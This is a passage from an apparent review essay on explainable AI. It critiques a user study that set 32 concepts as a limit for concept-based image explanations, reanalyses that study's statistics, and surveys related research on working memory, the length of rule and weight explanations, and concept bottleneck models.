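| 16 concepts | 25 | 10 | 27.5 s | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 5 | 46.2 s | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| 10 example images per scene | 25 | 10 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Concept recall is the share of a photo's labelled concepts that the participant ticked. The chance level for prediction accuracy is 25%.

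With more concepts, people took longer and found a smaller share of the concepts present, but their prediction accuracy barely changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that longer lists make people worse at recognising concepts and that concept-based explanations offer "little to no advantage" over example images for predicting the model's output.

The time spent on each concept fell from about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.7 with 16 and 1.4 with 32, because looking at the photo and choosing a scene take time however long the list is, and a longer list spreads that time over more concepts. A fixed 8 seconds plus 1.2 seconds for each concept gives 17.6, 27.2 and 46.4 seconds, all within 0.3 seconds of the measured medians. Each additional concept therefore added nearly the same amount of time, and the timings are little evidence that people hurried or became more careless as the list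 grew.

By the same formula, ticking through a list of 112 concepts would take almost two and a half minutes per photo, and a list of 660 would take about 13 minutes. These are extrapolations far beyond the tested range, and most people would surely give up or start skipping.

### How much of this could be chance

The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons and doesn't specify what the standard deviations were taken over. For accuracy, they can't be deviations across single answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so if 64.8% are right, the standard deviation across answers is √(0.648 × 0.352), or 47.8 percentage points, twice the published 23.9. The researchers probably computed an average for each participant and took the standard deviation across participants.

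On that reading, the uncertainty of each group's mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. This is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and the one a very large study would find. For the difference between 8 concepts and example images it is:

√(23.9²/25 + 30.2²/25) = 7.7 points

The measured difference is 4.8 points, or 0.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favour of the example images to about 20 points in favour of the concepts. "Little to no advantage" fairly describes the measured means, but the data are also compatible with a large advantage. With groups of this size, the true gap would have to be about 22 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a true gap of 4.8 points would take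 around 500 people per group.

The same applies to the flat accuracy across the three lists. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points from 8 to 32 concepts, with a standard error of 5.7, so the true change could range from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 10.

The fall in recall is better supported. From 8 to 32 concepts, recall falls by 14.9 points with a standard error of 6.6, or about 2.3 standard errors. If the length of the list made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance in roughly one study in forty. The separate steps are less certain, at 1.3 standard errors from 8 to 16 concepts and only 0.6 from 16 to 32. The figure of 2.3 may be an underestimate. Recall is calculated as a percentage for each photo, so the published standard deviations may be across photos instead of participants. If so, the participants' averages would vary less than the table suggests, and the group means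 would be more precise.

The published standard deviation for the group with example images is large, at 30.2 points. With ten photos each and an average of 60%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points between participants. If the published figure is a deviation across participants, some people could use the example images very well while others got little from them, much as Baer and colleagues found with heatmaps. The figure for 32 concepts is 22.2, close to the 21.5 that luck alone would produce with five photos each.

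### Whose predictions they were

Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy for the three concept groups from the concepts that participants ticked. They worked out which scene had the highest score based on each participant's ticked concepts, and counted the answer as correct if that scene was the model's output. They didn't use the scene that the participant chose afterwards.

This would make no difference if people always chose the scene with the highest score, but they didn't. In the discussion in the 2022 version, Ramaswamy and colleagues mention that participants chose a scene without the highest score "almost half the time", a remark the 2023 version leaves out. Choosing at random among four scenes would miss the highest score 75% of the time, so participants were paying some attention to the scores, though far from consistently.

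Neither version gives the accuracy of the participants' own choices, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that half of the answers followed the highest score, which was right about 64% of the time, and that the other half were spread at random over the remaining three scenes. The accuracy would then be:

0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × (36% / 3) = 38%

The real figure could be quite different, because participants may have had good reasons for ignoring the scores. Someone who noticed that Scene B had a large positive weight for "bed" could have guessed that it was a bedroom and recognised the photo as one, even after making a mistake when ticking concepts. But 38% is at least as plausible as 64%, and if it is right, the explanations conveyed much less than the published figures suggest.

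The experiment therefore measured how often people ticked concepts accurately enough for a formula to predict the model's output. This falls short of forward prediction, in which people predict the output themselves. The difference matters in practice because someone reading a concept-based explanation in a report has no interface to add up the weights.

### Why recall fell while accuracy stayed the same

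A longer list could lower recall in two ways. People may get tired, lose track or search less carefully, which is the usual interpretation of the study. Or the added concepts may be harder to spot. The 32-concept list on the published screen begins with wall, sky, floor, tree, person and road, and later includes ashcan, spotlight, bucket, pedestal and trade name. A bucket in a street scene may cover only a few dozen pixels, so it is easier to miss than the sky.

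The second possibility could account for the whole fall. Suppose that people found 71.7% of the eight original concepts however long the list was, and that half of the labelled concepts in a typical photo were additions from the longer list. Overall recall would still drop to 56.8% if people found 42% of the additions, which is believable for concepts like buckets and ashcans. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare recall for the same eight concepts alone and among 24 others. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report this comparison, although the ticks they collected would allow it for any concepts that appear on both lists.

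Some misses may also come from disagreements about words. The list has separate entries for "stairs" and "stairway", and for "plant", "pot" and "flowerpot". A participant who sees a flight of steps and ticks only "stairs" or only "stairway" may lose a point, depending on which word the annotator used. "Trade name" apparently means a shop's name on its front, and many Americans now would say "trash can" instead of "ashcan". A longer list gives more chances for such mismatches, which are unrelated to how many concepts a person can hold in mind.

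Recall also ignores false ticks, so a participant who ticked every box would score 100%. The study doesn't report how often people ticked concepts that weren't there, so it can't show whether people with longer lists became worse at judging photos or just more cautious about ticking.

Perfect ticking would have given 100% accuracy, so wrong or missing ticks, as judged by the dataset's labels, account for the whole shortfall of about 35 points. People made more mistakes with 32 concepts than with 8, but the shortfall was the same, so the average mistake lowered accuracy less with the longer list. The most likely reason is that the additional concepts have small weights. On the 32-concept screen, "skyscraper" takes 2.73 off the score for Scene D, while "trade name" takes off 0.11 and "mountain" adds 0.07, so missing a mountain there barely changes the score. Each concept on a short list tends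 to matter more, as "floor" did in the practice example.

The filter on the photos also hides the main benefit of a longer explanation. Formulas with more concepts usually reproduce more of the model's outputs, but the experiment only used photos on which the formulas were already right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 8-concept formulas matched the model on 60% of ordinary photos and the 32-concept formulas on 80%. If people's ticks led to the right scene on those photos as often as in the experiment, people would get at least 39% of all photos right with 8 concepts (0.60 × 64.8) and at least 51% with 32 (0.80 × 63.6). So the longer list could be clearly better in ordinary use even if accuracy is equal on the filtered photos.

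### The comparison with example images

Ramaswamy and colleagues chose example images as the alternative partly because an earlier study by Jeyakumar and colleagues found that people preferred them to saliency maps. The comparison favoured the concepts in several ways. The filter ensured that the formulas were right on every photo, but a photo didn't have to resemble the ten examples of its scene. Only participants in the concept groups got a practice round. The interface also turned their ticks into a prediction without error, while people with example images had to choose for themselves.

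Despite this help, the concept groups scored only three to five points higher, and people took at least 50% longer on each photo. If the rough estimate of 38% is close to correct, people who looked at example images scored about 20 points higher than people who read formulas. The experiment gives no good evidence that people learn more about a model from a weighted list of concepts than from ten example photos.

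The experiment also can't show how either kind of explanation compares with an attribution map, because no group saw one. There was no group without explanations either, but it would have been of limited use for this task. People who know only that the options are called A, B, C and D can only guess, so 25% is a reasonable estimate of their accuracy. Participants did clearly better than that with both kinds of explanation. In ordinary use, however, people know that the classes are called "bedroom" and "street", and they can predict many outputs from the names alone. Because the experiment hid the names, it can't show how much a concept-based explanation would add to that knowledge.

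Even the 25% is only approximate for the concept groups. If a participant ticked nothing, the constants alone would decide the result. In the practice example, this would always be Scene 3, whose constant is 2.02. Participants might do considerably better than chance by ticking a few obvious concepts, such as "wall" or "sky", without inspecting the photo carefully. The paper doesn't report how accurate the formulas are when only the two or three most obvious concepts are ticked, which would have been a useful comparison.

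The researchers expect the results to hold for people who know more about machine learning, since the task only involves finding things in photos. That seems right for everyday concepts such as beds and roads. It is less obvious for specialised concepts such as bone spurs in an x-ray, because a radiologist would recognise far more of them than a layperson and might get through a long list much faster.

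### What the number 32 rests on

The abstract of the 2023 paper calls 32 an "upper bound", beyond which explanations become "much less practically useful". The experiment can't establish such a bound because 32 was the longest list in it. That would have required testing longer lists, for example of 64 and 128 concepts. The results within the tested range show no sign of a limit at 32 either. Accuracy was level, and the measured fall in recall was larger between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32.

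Two other observations support the number, though neither measures what people are able to do. First, the researchers had to halve the number of photos for the longest list. At 46 seconds a photo, ten photos would have taken nearly eight minutes, compared with about three with 8 concepts. The pilot studies for *HIVE* had a similar problem with a model that makes up to ten decisions in a row, so participants in that study made only the last two decisions themselves. Second, when the researchers separately asked their participants which explanations they preferred, most chose those with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and few wanted 64.

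More accurately, when the interface did the arithmetic, people could use a shared list of 32 concepts about as well as a list of 8, but they took 2.7 times as long and overlooked more of the concepts. Keeping lists short is sensible for the time saved alone. The experiment would justify recommending 8 concepts as readily as 32, since accuracy was not measurably lower with the shorter list. People who have to keep the weights in mind without the interface may well reach a limit much sooner.

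The figure has nevertheless become a convention. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, treated it as established that people can reason with only a small number of concepts, "typically" 16 or 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still cites 32 as a strict upper bound and adds that accuracy was highest with 8 concepts. Mean accuracy was highest with 8, but the difference was only about a quarter of a standard error.

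### Whether anyone has repeated it

No one appears to have replicated the experiment, either with the original materials or with new list lengths. Later studies of concept-based explanations address other questions. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people notice that a simulated AI can't tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied experts and laypeople correcting a model's concept values. *ConSim* (2025) measures prediction from concept-based explanations, but it uses language models instead of human participants and describes this as an approximation that can't replace studies with people.

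*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models. It still lists as an open challenge how to find a concept set that is sufficient for the task and small enough for users to inspect.

A repeat of the experiment would need to report the scenes that participants choose, include the same eight concepts in every list, use unfiltered photos, and test lists of well over 32 concepts. It would be fairly cheap. The original study cost about $800, or $6.40 per participant. At that rate, four groups of 500 participants, enough to detect a difference of five points, would cost about $13,000, and somewhat more if the lists were longer.

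## Why longer explanations are harder to use

In the experiment with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, people with longer lists took more time and overlooked a larger share of the concepts. Such a result could have at least four causes, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, which holds only a few items at once | Errors rise steeply beyond a certain number of items | Keeping the explanation in view, or grouping items |
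| Visual search | Each item adds about the same time and its own risk of a miss | Leaving out things that are hard to spot |
| Arithmetic | Errors grow with the number of weights to combine, mostly when scores are close | Letting the interface do the sum |
| Loss of effort | Answers get worse late in a session | Asking fewer questions |

Adding up the concept weights could by itself be a serious burden. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) assume that people take about one second to read a number and two seconds to do a mental calculation. At that rate, reading and adding the weights of ten concepts takes 30 seconds for one class and two minutes for four. The interface in the concept experiment added the weights for participants, so arithmetic can't explain the lower recall there.

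### Seven items, four items and chunks

The best-known figure for working memory, about seven items, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven in different experiments was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". In the experiments on memory span, an experimenter read out a list at one item per second, and the listener repeated it. People managed about nine binary digits but only about five one-syllable English words, and for many other materials the span was around seven.

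The number of words people can hold in short-term memory is fairly close to the number of binary digits they can hold, even though a word carries far more information. Miller concluded that this memory is limited by the number of "chunks", or familiar units, and hardly at all by how much each chunk contains. People can therefore remember more by building larger chunks. Someone who has learned to read 101 as 5, 000 as 0 and 100 as 4 can remember the nine digits 101000100 as 504.

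This takes practice, because the translation has to be almost automatic, or the listener loses the next group while working out the last one. In an experiment by Sidney Smith that Miller describes, people who had studied such a code for five or ten minutes remembered more binary digits than before, but fewer than the researchers had expected. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 digits.

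*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and lowered the estimate to three to five chunks, with an average of about four. This limit appears only under certain conditions, such as when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger chunks. Psychologists still disagree about what to count, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes.

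Neither number applies directly to a list that stays on the screen. A person ticking concepts can read "sofa", look for one, tick the box if it's there and forget about it. The screen keeps a record of the concepts and answers, so 32 concepts require more steps than 8 but no more memory at any one moment. Even someone adding weights by hand needs to remember only a running total and the next weight.

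Another of Miller's examples is closer to the ticking task. Listeners heard tones that varied in eight ways and made a yes-or-no judgement about each of the eight. Perfect judgements would have conveyed 8 bits of information, enough to distinguish 256 tones, but listeners achieved 6.9 bits, enough for about 120. More generally, Miller argued that judging more attributes increases the total information but lowers the accuracy for each attribute. Recall of image concepts fell in a similar way, although a photo stays in view while a tone lasts only a moment.

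Memory matters much more once the explanation is out of view. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the contents of short-term memory last only about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. People may also remember the right items but mix up which ones belong together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that with longer word lists, people mostly confused the correct word with others from the same list and very rarely chose a word from outside it. Someone recalling an explanation could likewise remember both "grass" and "wall" but swap their weights. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and argued that there was also a separate limit on the number of words people could remember, at least when the same words were repeated across trials. Concept lists also repeat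 the same names with every photo.

Rawshan and colleagues asked 340 participants to predict which of two classes a model would assign to a wine or a mushroom, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others. Chance was 50%. With decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine when the tree was hidden. With lists of weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference.

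The weights may have been easier to remember, or people may have barely used them even when they were visible. For mushrooms, accuracy was only 65.6% with the weights in view. Participants also learned the model's answer after every trial, so they could pick up some of its behaviour without any explanation.

### Rules with more lines and new terms

Two experiments from the same group at Harvard varied the length of an explanation that stayed on the screen. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine that suited an imaginary alien, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them control the length exactly.

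Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, ran six experiments with 100 people each. Participants saw facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Two experiments, one about recipes and one about medicines, tested rule sets of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Participants took 3.8 seconds longer per extra line with recipes and 3.3 seconds longer with medicines, so ten lines took roughly half a minute longer than two. Ratings fell by 0.17 and 0.19 points per line on a ten-point scale.

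Narayanan and colleagues write that their variations had little effect on accuracy, but their figures suggest that length had a substantial effect. They report weights of −0.0116 per line for recipes and −0.0171 for medicines from what they describe as a logistic regression, where such weights would mean almost no effect. But the recipe experiment had only 1,056 answers, so a logistic regression would give the recipe weight a standard error of at least about 0.019, which is too large for the published p-value of 0.004. The numbers do fit an ordinary linear regression, in which accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points per line for recipes and 1.7 for medicines. From 2 to 10 lines, that is a loss of about 9 points for recipes and 14 for medicines. Only the medicine result remains significant after correction for the 30 tests in the paper.

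In a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and added two tasks, forward prediction and judging whether a change to one fact would change the answer. The explanations had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each extra line added only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. (They describe this effect as significant only for recipes, but the p-values in their table are lower for medicines, so they probably swapped the two in the text.) Perceived difficulty rose by 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale.

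The length of the explanation had no measurable effect on accuracy this time. The published errors suggest that people answered about 90% of the recipe questions correctly. If so, the data rule out a drop in accuracy of more than about five percentage points between explanations of 2 lines and 10 lines.

Participant selection may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Both excluded people who failed the practice questions. In the experiments on length, 81% of recruits remained in the first study but only 43% in the second, where the practice questions covered all three tasks. Lage and colleagues therefore measured the effect of length on people who were unusually good at following rules. Both studies also asked participants to put accuracy before speed, which encourages people to spend more time on a harder question rather than get it wrong.

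These results fit the extra effort of reading and searching better than a fixed memory limit, since people could still use ten lines. However, a sudden change at four or seven lines would be hard to see in either study, because each tested only three lengths and summarised the results with a linear trend. Accumulated tiredness is an unlikely cause, because every participant saw short and long rule sets in a random order, so tiredness should have affected both about equally.

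Each new term in an explanation slows people down more than each new line. A rule set might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use "windy" in a later rule. In the study by Lage and colleagues, each such term added about 6 seconds to people's response time, as much as five or six extra lines did. This was partly because people needed every new term to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. The new terms didn't reduce accuracy, and in one experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, accuracy rose with the number of new terms, perhaps because people read more carefully.

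### Two weights or eight

The clearest evidence that a longer explanation can make people's predictions worse comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, whose final version appeared in 2021. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The simpler version used two features:

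price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions. The groups therefore differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

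The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. After ten training examples, the others guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. People who saw two weights made the smallest errors, 12 standard errors below the average of the other groups. People who saw eight weights made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same ranking.

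Estimates based on the published variance analysis show that, with two features, showing the weights reduced the error by about 7 standard errors. With eight features, it increased the error by about 2.0 standard errors in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second. The harm is therefore much less certain than the benefit, although it appeared in both experiments.

Arithmetic is a likely cause, because participants had to multiply and add as many as eight terms without help from the interface. The longer formula was also harder to understand. For example, it gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers tested only two and eight features, so the results can't show where between them the difficulty begins.

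The experiments also measured whether people noticed the model's mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula priced it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.29) and only a marginal one in the second (p = 0.045).

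Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. In a later experiment with 800 people and only the two-feature model, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. This supports the idea that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. But two weights and a constant are few enough to hold in memory, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload", and shortening the list would not solve the problem.

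The more recent study by Rawshan and colleagues also varied the size of the explanation. Participants saw either three or six weights, or a tree with either two or three levels of questions. Size had no significant effect on accuracy. However, with a minimum of only 20 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and an increase from three to six is much smaller than one from two to eight.

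Interviews with 24 students, who thought aloud while doing the task, suggest another reason. Many didn't calculate the full sum. They focused on the largest contributions, rounded heavily or looked only at whether each weight was positive or negative. One participant found the method unreliable when the total was close to zero, which fits the arithmetic explanation. Adding a few more small weights makes little difference to people who ignore them.

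### Time, accuracy and satisfaction compared

| Study | Sizes compared | Time | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 2, 6 or 10 rules | 3.3–3.8 s more per rule | 1.2–1.7 points lower per rule | Lower |
| Lage and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 rules | 1.0–1.2 s more per rule | No clear change | Lower |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 or 8 visible weights | Not a main outcome | Predictions of the model much worse with 8 | Not a main outcome |
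| Rawshan and colleagues | 3 or 6 weights; 2 or 3 tree levels | Not a main outcome | No significant change | Not a main outcome |

Longer explanations took more time to use in both studies that measured time, as they did with image concepts. The effect on accuracy depended much more on the task. It was clearest when people had to combine many weights themselves, and absent when carefully selected participants followed rules at their own pace. A designer who wants to use 32 concepts therefore has more reason to worry about how much arithmetic people must do than about the number of concepts.

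Participants were less satisfied with longer explanations in both rule experiments, but their ratings may partly reflect how long the task took. Lage and colleagues point out that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where both studies recruited, workers who finish faster earn more per hour. A worker could dislike a ten-line explanation only because it takes longer to read.

More information can also make people less willing to accept a decision. In April 2026 the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported on an experiment with 1,107 delivery riders, who read explanations of a fine imposed by an AI system. Riders were more accepting when the explanation either gave details of their own delivery or described how they could have avoided the fine, but less accepting when it did both. The researchers, from Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia, attribute this to cognitive overload. Another possibility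 is that a message combining a rider's exact delay with advice on what the rider should have done sounds like a reprimand.

### Grouping and revealing details in steps

Replacing several concepts with one name, as chunking suggests, may not make an explanation easier to use. The rule experiments tested something similar. People were faster when a rule spelled out "checking the news or coughing" than when it used the new name "windy", by 12 to 15 seconds in the first study and 8 to 13 in the second. The researchers had expected the opposite.

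Defining a name adds a line to the explanation. At the measured time per line, this would account for most of the difference in the first study but only about 3 seconds of it in the second. The rest may come from the effort of learning the name. Every question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't practise a definition until it became automatic, as Smith had done with binary digits. These results are a reason to avoid invented group names, but a familiar one such as "bathroom fixtures", for toilet, bathtub and shower, might work much better.

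The size of the unit also matters in explanations of text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that increasing the number of highlighted features from one to three did not further improve predictions of a language model's answers. Highlighting whole sentences was more useful than highlighting isolated words. A sentence keeps related words together, so its benefit may come more from the information it preserves than from any effect on memory.

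Another approach is to show a short explanation first and add detail only when someone needs it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) argues for letting users request the details, an idea that interface designers have used since early word processors. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that starting with a simplified or general explanation helps people understand a system more accurately.

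*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) explains a house-price model with a formula that has one set of weights for typical houses and adds corrections for houses of 2,500 square feet or more. Each additional 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the predicted price of a typical house. For a large house, the correction raises that amount by $120,000, to $215,000. An L1 penalty limits the number of corrections so people have less to learn.

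On average, a single formula for all houses missed the model's predicted price by $68,400. Two separate formulas reduced this error to $48,500. The version with corrections reduced it to $53,800, keeping about three quarters of the improvement while reusing much of what people had already learned. In a preliminary study with 14 students, participants found the corrections easier to remember than two separate formulas. The experimenters guided them through the task, so the study produced no accuracy scores.

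*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten people three explanations one after another and ten others all three at once, then assessed usability and satisfaction. A comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of more than about 1.25 standard deviations. In interviews for *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations delivered in parts on very small screens, 28 participants wanted more control over the length, and some liked being able to switch the explanation off.

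Stepwise display seems to be untested for lists of image concepts. It would suit them only if the first few concepts were enough for most photos. In the golf-course formula, for example, "grass" and "building" have the largest weights, but if a photo contained neither, the reader would need the rest of the list.

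## What is lost when an explanation is cut to a few concepts

An explanation with fewer concepts can describe fewer differences between photos. If each concept is either present or absent, three concepts allow 2³ = 8 combinations and six allow 64. The explanation has to predict the same output for every photo with the same combination, so when the model gives two such photos different outputs, the explanation is wrong about at least one of them. Cutting concepts therefore tends to lower explanation correctness, the share of the model's outputs that the explanation reproduces.

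On the photos used to fit the formulas, the best long list of concepts always does at least as well as the best short one, because an 8-concept formula is a 16-concept formula with eight weights of zero. On new photos, extra concepts can make the formula less accurate if their weights reflect coincidences in the probe dataset.

### How an L1 penalty shortens the list

The simplest case is an ordinary regression with uncorrelated concepts on the same scale. There, an L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount t and stops at zero:

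new weight = sign(a) × max(|a| − t, 0)

Here a is the weight without the penalty, and t grows with the strength of the penalty. Applying this to the golf-course formula gives a rough illustration, if its published weights stand in for unpenalised ones:

| Concept | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 2.61 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| building | −1.94 | −0.94 | −0.14 |
| sky | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
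| wall | −1.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| person | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| road | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the squares of the weights would instead divide them all by the same number, so no concept would drop out. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but the L1 penalty has the same kind of effect.

The penalty removes the concepts that reduce the average error least. A concept that decides the output in one photo out of a thousand is removed early, even if no other concept can explain that photo. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so the short formula understates how much grass matters.

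### Which length people chose

Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted this penalty to produce explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and asked participants which they preferred. Participants had already done the ticking task, which used only photos that the formulas got right. They now learned that the formulas sometimes disagree with the model. They saw explanations of several lengths for the scene "embassy" and a bar chart of explanation correctness at each length, then chose one and explained why.

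| Most concepts allowed | Chose this | Chose this or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 12% |
| 8 | 28% | 40% |
| 16 | 33% | 73% |
| 32 | 21% | 94% |
| 64 | 6% | 100% |

(The 12% is what remains after the four published figures.)

The paper correctly concludes that most participants wanted a limit of 32 concepts, but almost three quarters wanted 16 or fewer, so the same answers would support a limit of 16. The lead of 16 over 8 is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The evidence that participants disliked 64 is stronger, since the gap between 64 and 32 is about three standard errors.

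Some participants wanted as few concepts as possible ("the lesser, the better"). One considered 32 a lot and 16 enough, and another chose 16 because correctness differed so little between explanation lengths. Others put correctness first. One of them called 32 the most correct option, although 64 was also available and participants were told on the page that more concepts generally did better.

These answers show how people weigh brevity against correctness when they are told how much correctness a shorter explanation loses. The prediction task couldn't show this, because the explanations' errors weren't visible in its photos. If the bars had shown correctness rising more steeply with the number of concepts, more people would probably have accepted a long list. The options may also have affected the choice, since people offered an ordered range often choose one near the middle, and 16 was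 the middle option. If the options had been 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, they might have chosen 4.

No participant had used explanations of more than one length, so they had to guess how hard the other lengths would be. Prediction accuracy was nearly the same with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, so the preference for 16 doesn't show that people perform best with 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect developers debugging a model to accept longer explanations than ordinary users would.

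For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers showed mock-ups of several kinds of explanation to users of Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Users wanted practical information that would help them work with the app more than they wanted technical detail. Ramaswamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Merlin study, report that people preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps and example images because these explanations resemble human reasoning. But a mock-up contains only the errors its designer includes, so this preference doesn't show whether users would tolerate the errors of a real explanation.

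### How designers set the number

In *UFO*, a method by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the designer sets the number of concepts, K, and the method searches for the K concepts and the weights that best reproduce the model. A penalty on all of a concept's weights together removes the least useful concepts from every class's formula, so K is the total number of concepts across all classes. The researchers used 16 concepts for a model that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, and 32 for a model with 16 groups of scenes and for one with 365 scenes, of which they explained 20. They justified both numbers with their earlier experiment.

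The experiment supports this only weakly, because its participants compared just four scenes using up to 32 concepts, which makes at most 128 weights. Twenty scenes with 32 concepts can have 640 weights.

*UFO* reports no results for different values of K, but it does vary the form of the concept values. The researchers measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the model's, where lower is better. With values of only 0 or 1, the distance was 4.20 for the indoor–outdoor model, 2.95 for the grouped scenes and 4.12 for the individual scenes. With unrestricted numbers, it fell to 0.93, 1.26 and 2.20. Probabilities didn't always fall in between, and for the indoor–outdoor model they did worse than zeros and ones (6.79). So an explanation can keep every concept and still match the model's outputs much less closely because it rounds each value to yes or no. People in the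 ticking experiment used only yes-or-no values.

The concepts in an explanation also depended on what it was fitted to. With yes-or-no values for the concepts, a version fitted to all of the model's scores explained "bedroom" mainly with bed, building and pillow, while a version fitted only to the top answer used cap, buffet and saucepan.

In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is part of the model. Cutting the list of concepts can therefore make the model less accurate, but it can't create a mismatch between the explanation and the model. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) builds such models without human concept labels. It creates a list of concepts automatically, runs an existing network on the training images, learns to convert the network's internal values into concept values, and fits a sparse final layer that computes the class. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*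 (2023) objects that designers have to choose, more or less arbitrarily, a sparsity or accuracy target for each application. Its own method infers which concepts are present in each example.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed a standard way to count. Their "number of effective concepts" (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. They control it with an elastic net, a penalty that mixes the L1 kind with the squared kind:

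λ × [(1 − α) × ½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁]

W contains the final layer's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mixture, with α = 1 giving a pure L1 penalty. *Show and Tell* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to explain each class with a few concepts.

With an average of five concepts per class, VLG-CBM was 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points more accurate than existing methods on five image benchmarks. Averaged over several such concept counts, its lead was 0.45 to 29.78 points. The methods therefore seem to differ most when they use few concepts. VLG-CBM's advantage may come partly from its concepts, since it uses only those that an object detector finds in the images. This excludes ideas that no photo can show, such as "loud music", which the label-free method used.

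A model with a low NEC uses few concepts per class, which is different from using many and showing only the top few. Srivastava and colleagues found that in two earlier models, including the label-free one, concepts outside the top five contributed a significant part of the score. A list of the top five would leave that part out, whereas the list would be complete for a class that uses only five concepts. But an NEC of five is an average, so some classes may use many more, and a model with 365 scene classes would still have 1,825 weights in total.

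*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts that matter for a single image. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the output when the method erases every other concept from the network's internal values. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the output. For some photos of ships, "harbour" alone preserved the output.

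Most of these explanations have eight or fewer concepts, which the paper compares with the supposed limit of 32. This comparison makes the explanations look easier to use than they are, because one image can have hundreds of them. For photos that a ResNet18 correctly classified as cars, one search procedure found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. A reader needs far fewer to understand the general pattern, since ten or fewer explanations covered every image in most of the cases tested. The search also favoured short explanations, because one of its three procedures stopped at two concepts. Even a short explanation can be baffling. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for satellite images that CLIP correctly labelled "annual crop".

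These works use similar numbers to count quite different things:

| Work | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, the experiment | 8, 16 or 32 | Concepts on one list for four scenes |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, *UFO* | 16 or 32 | Concepts on one list for all classes |
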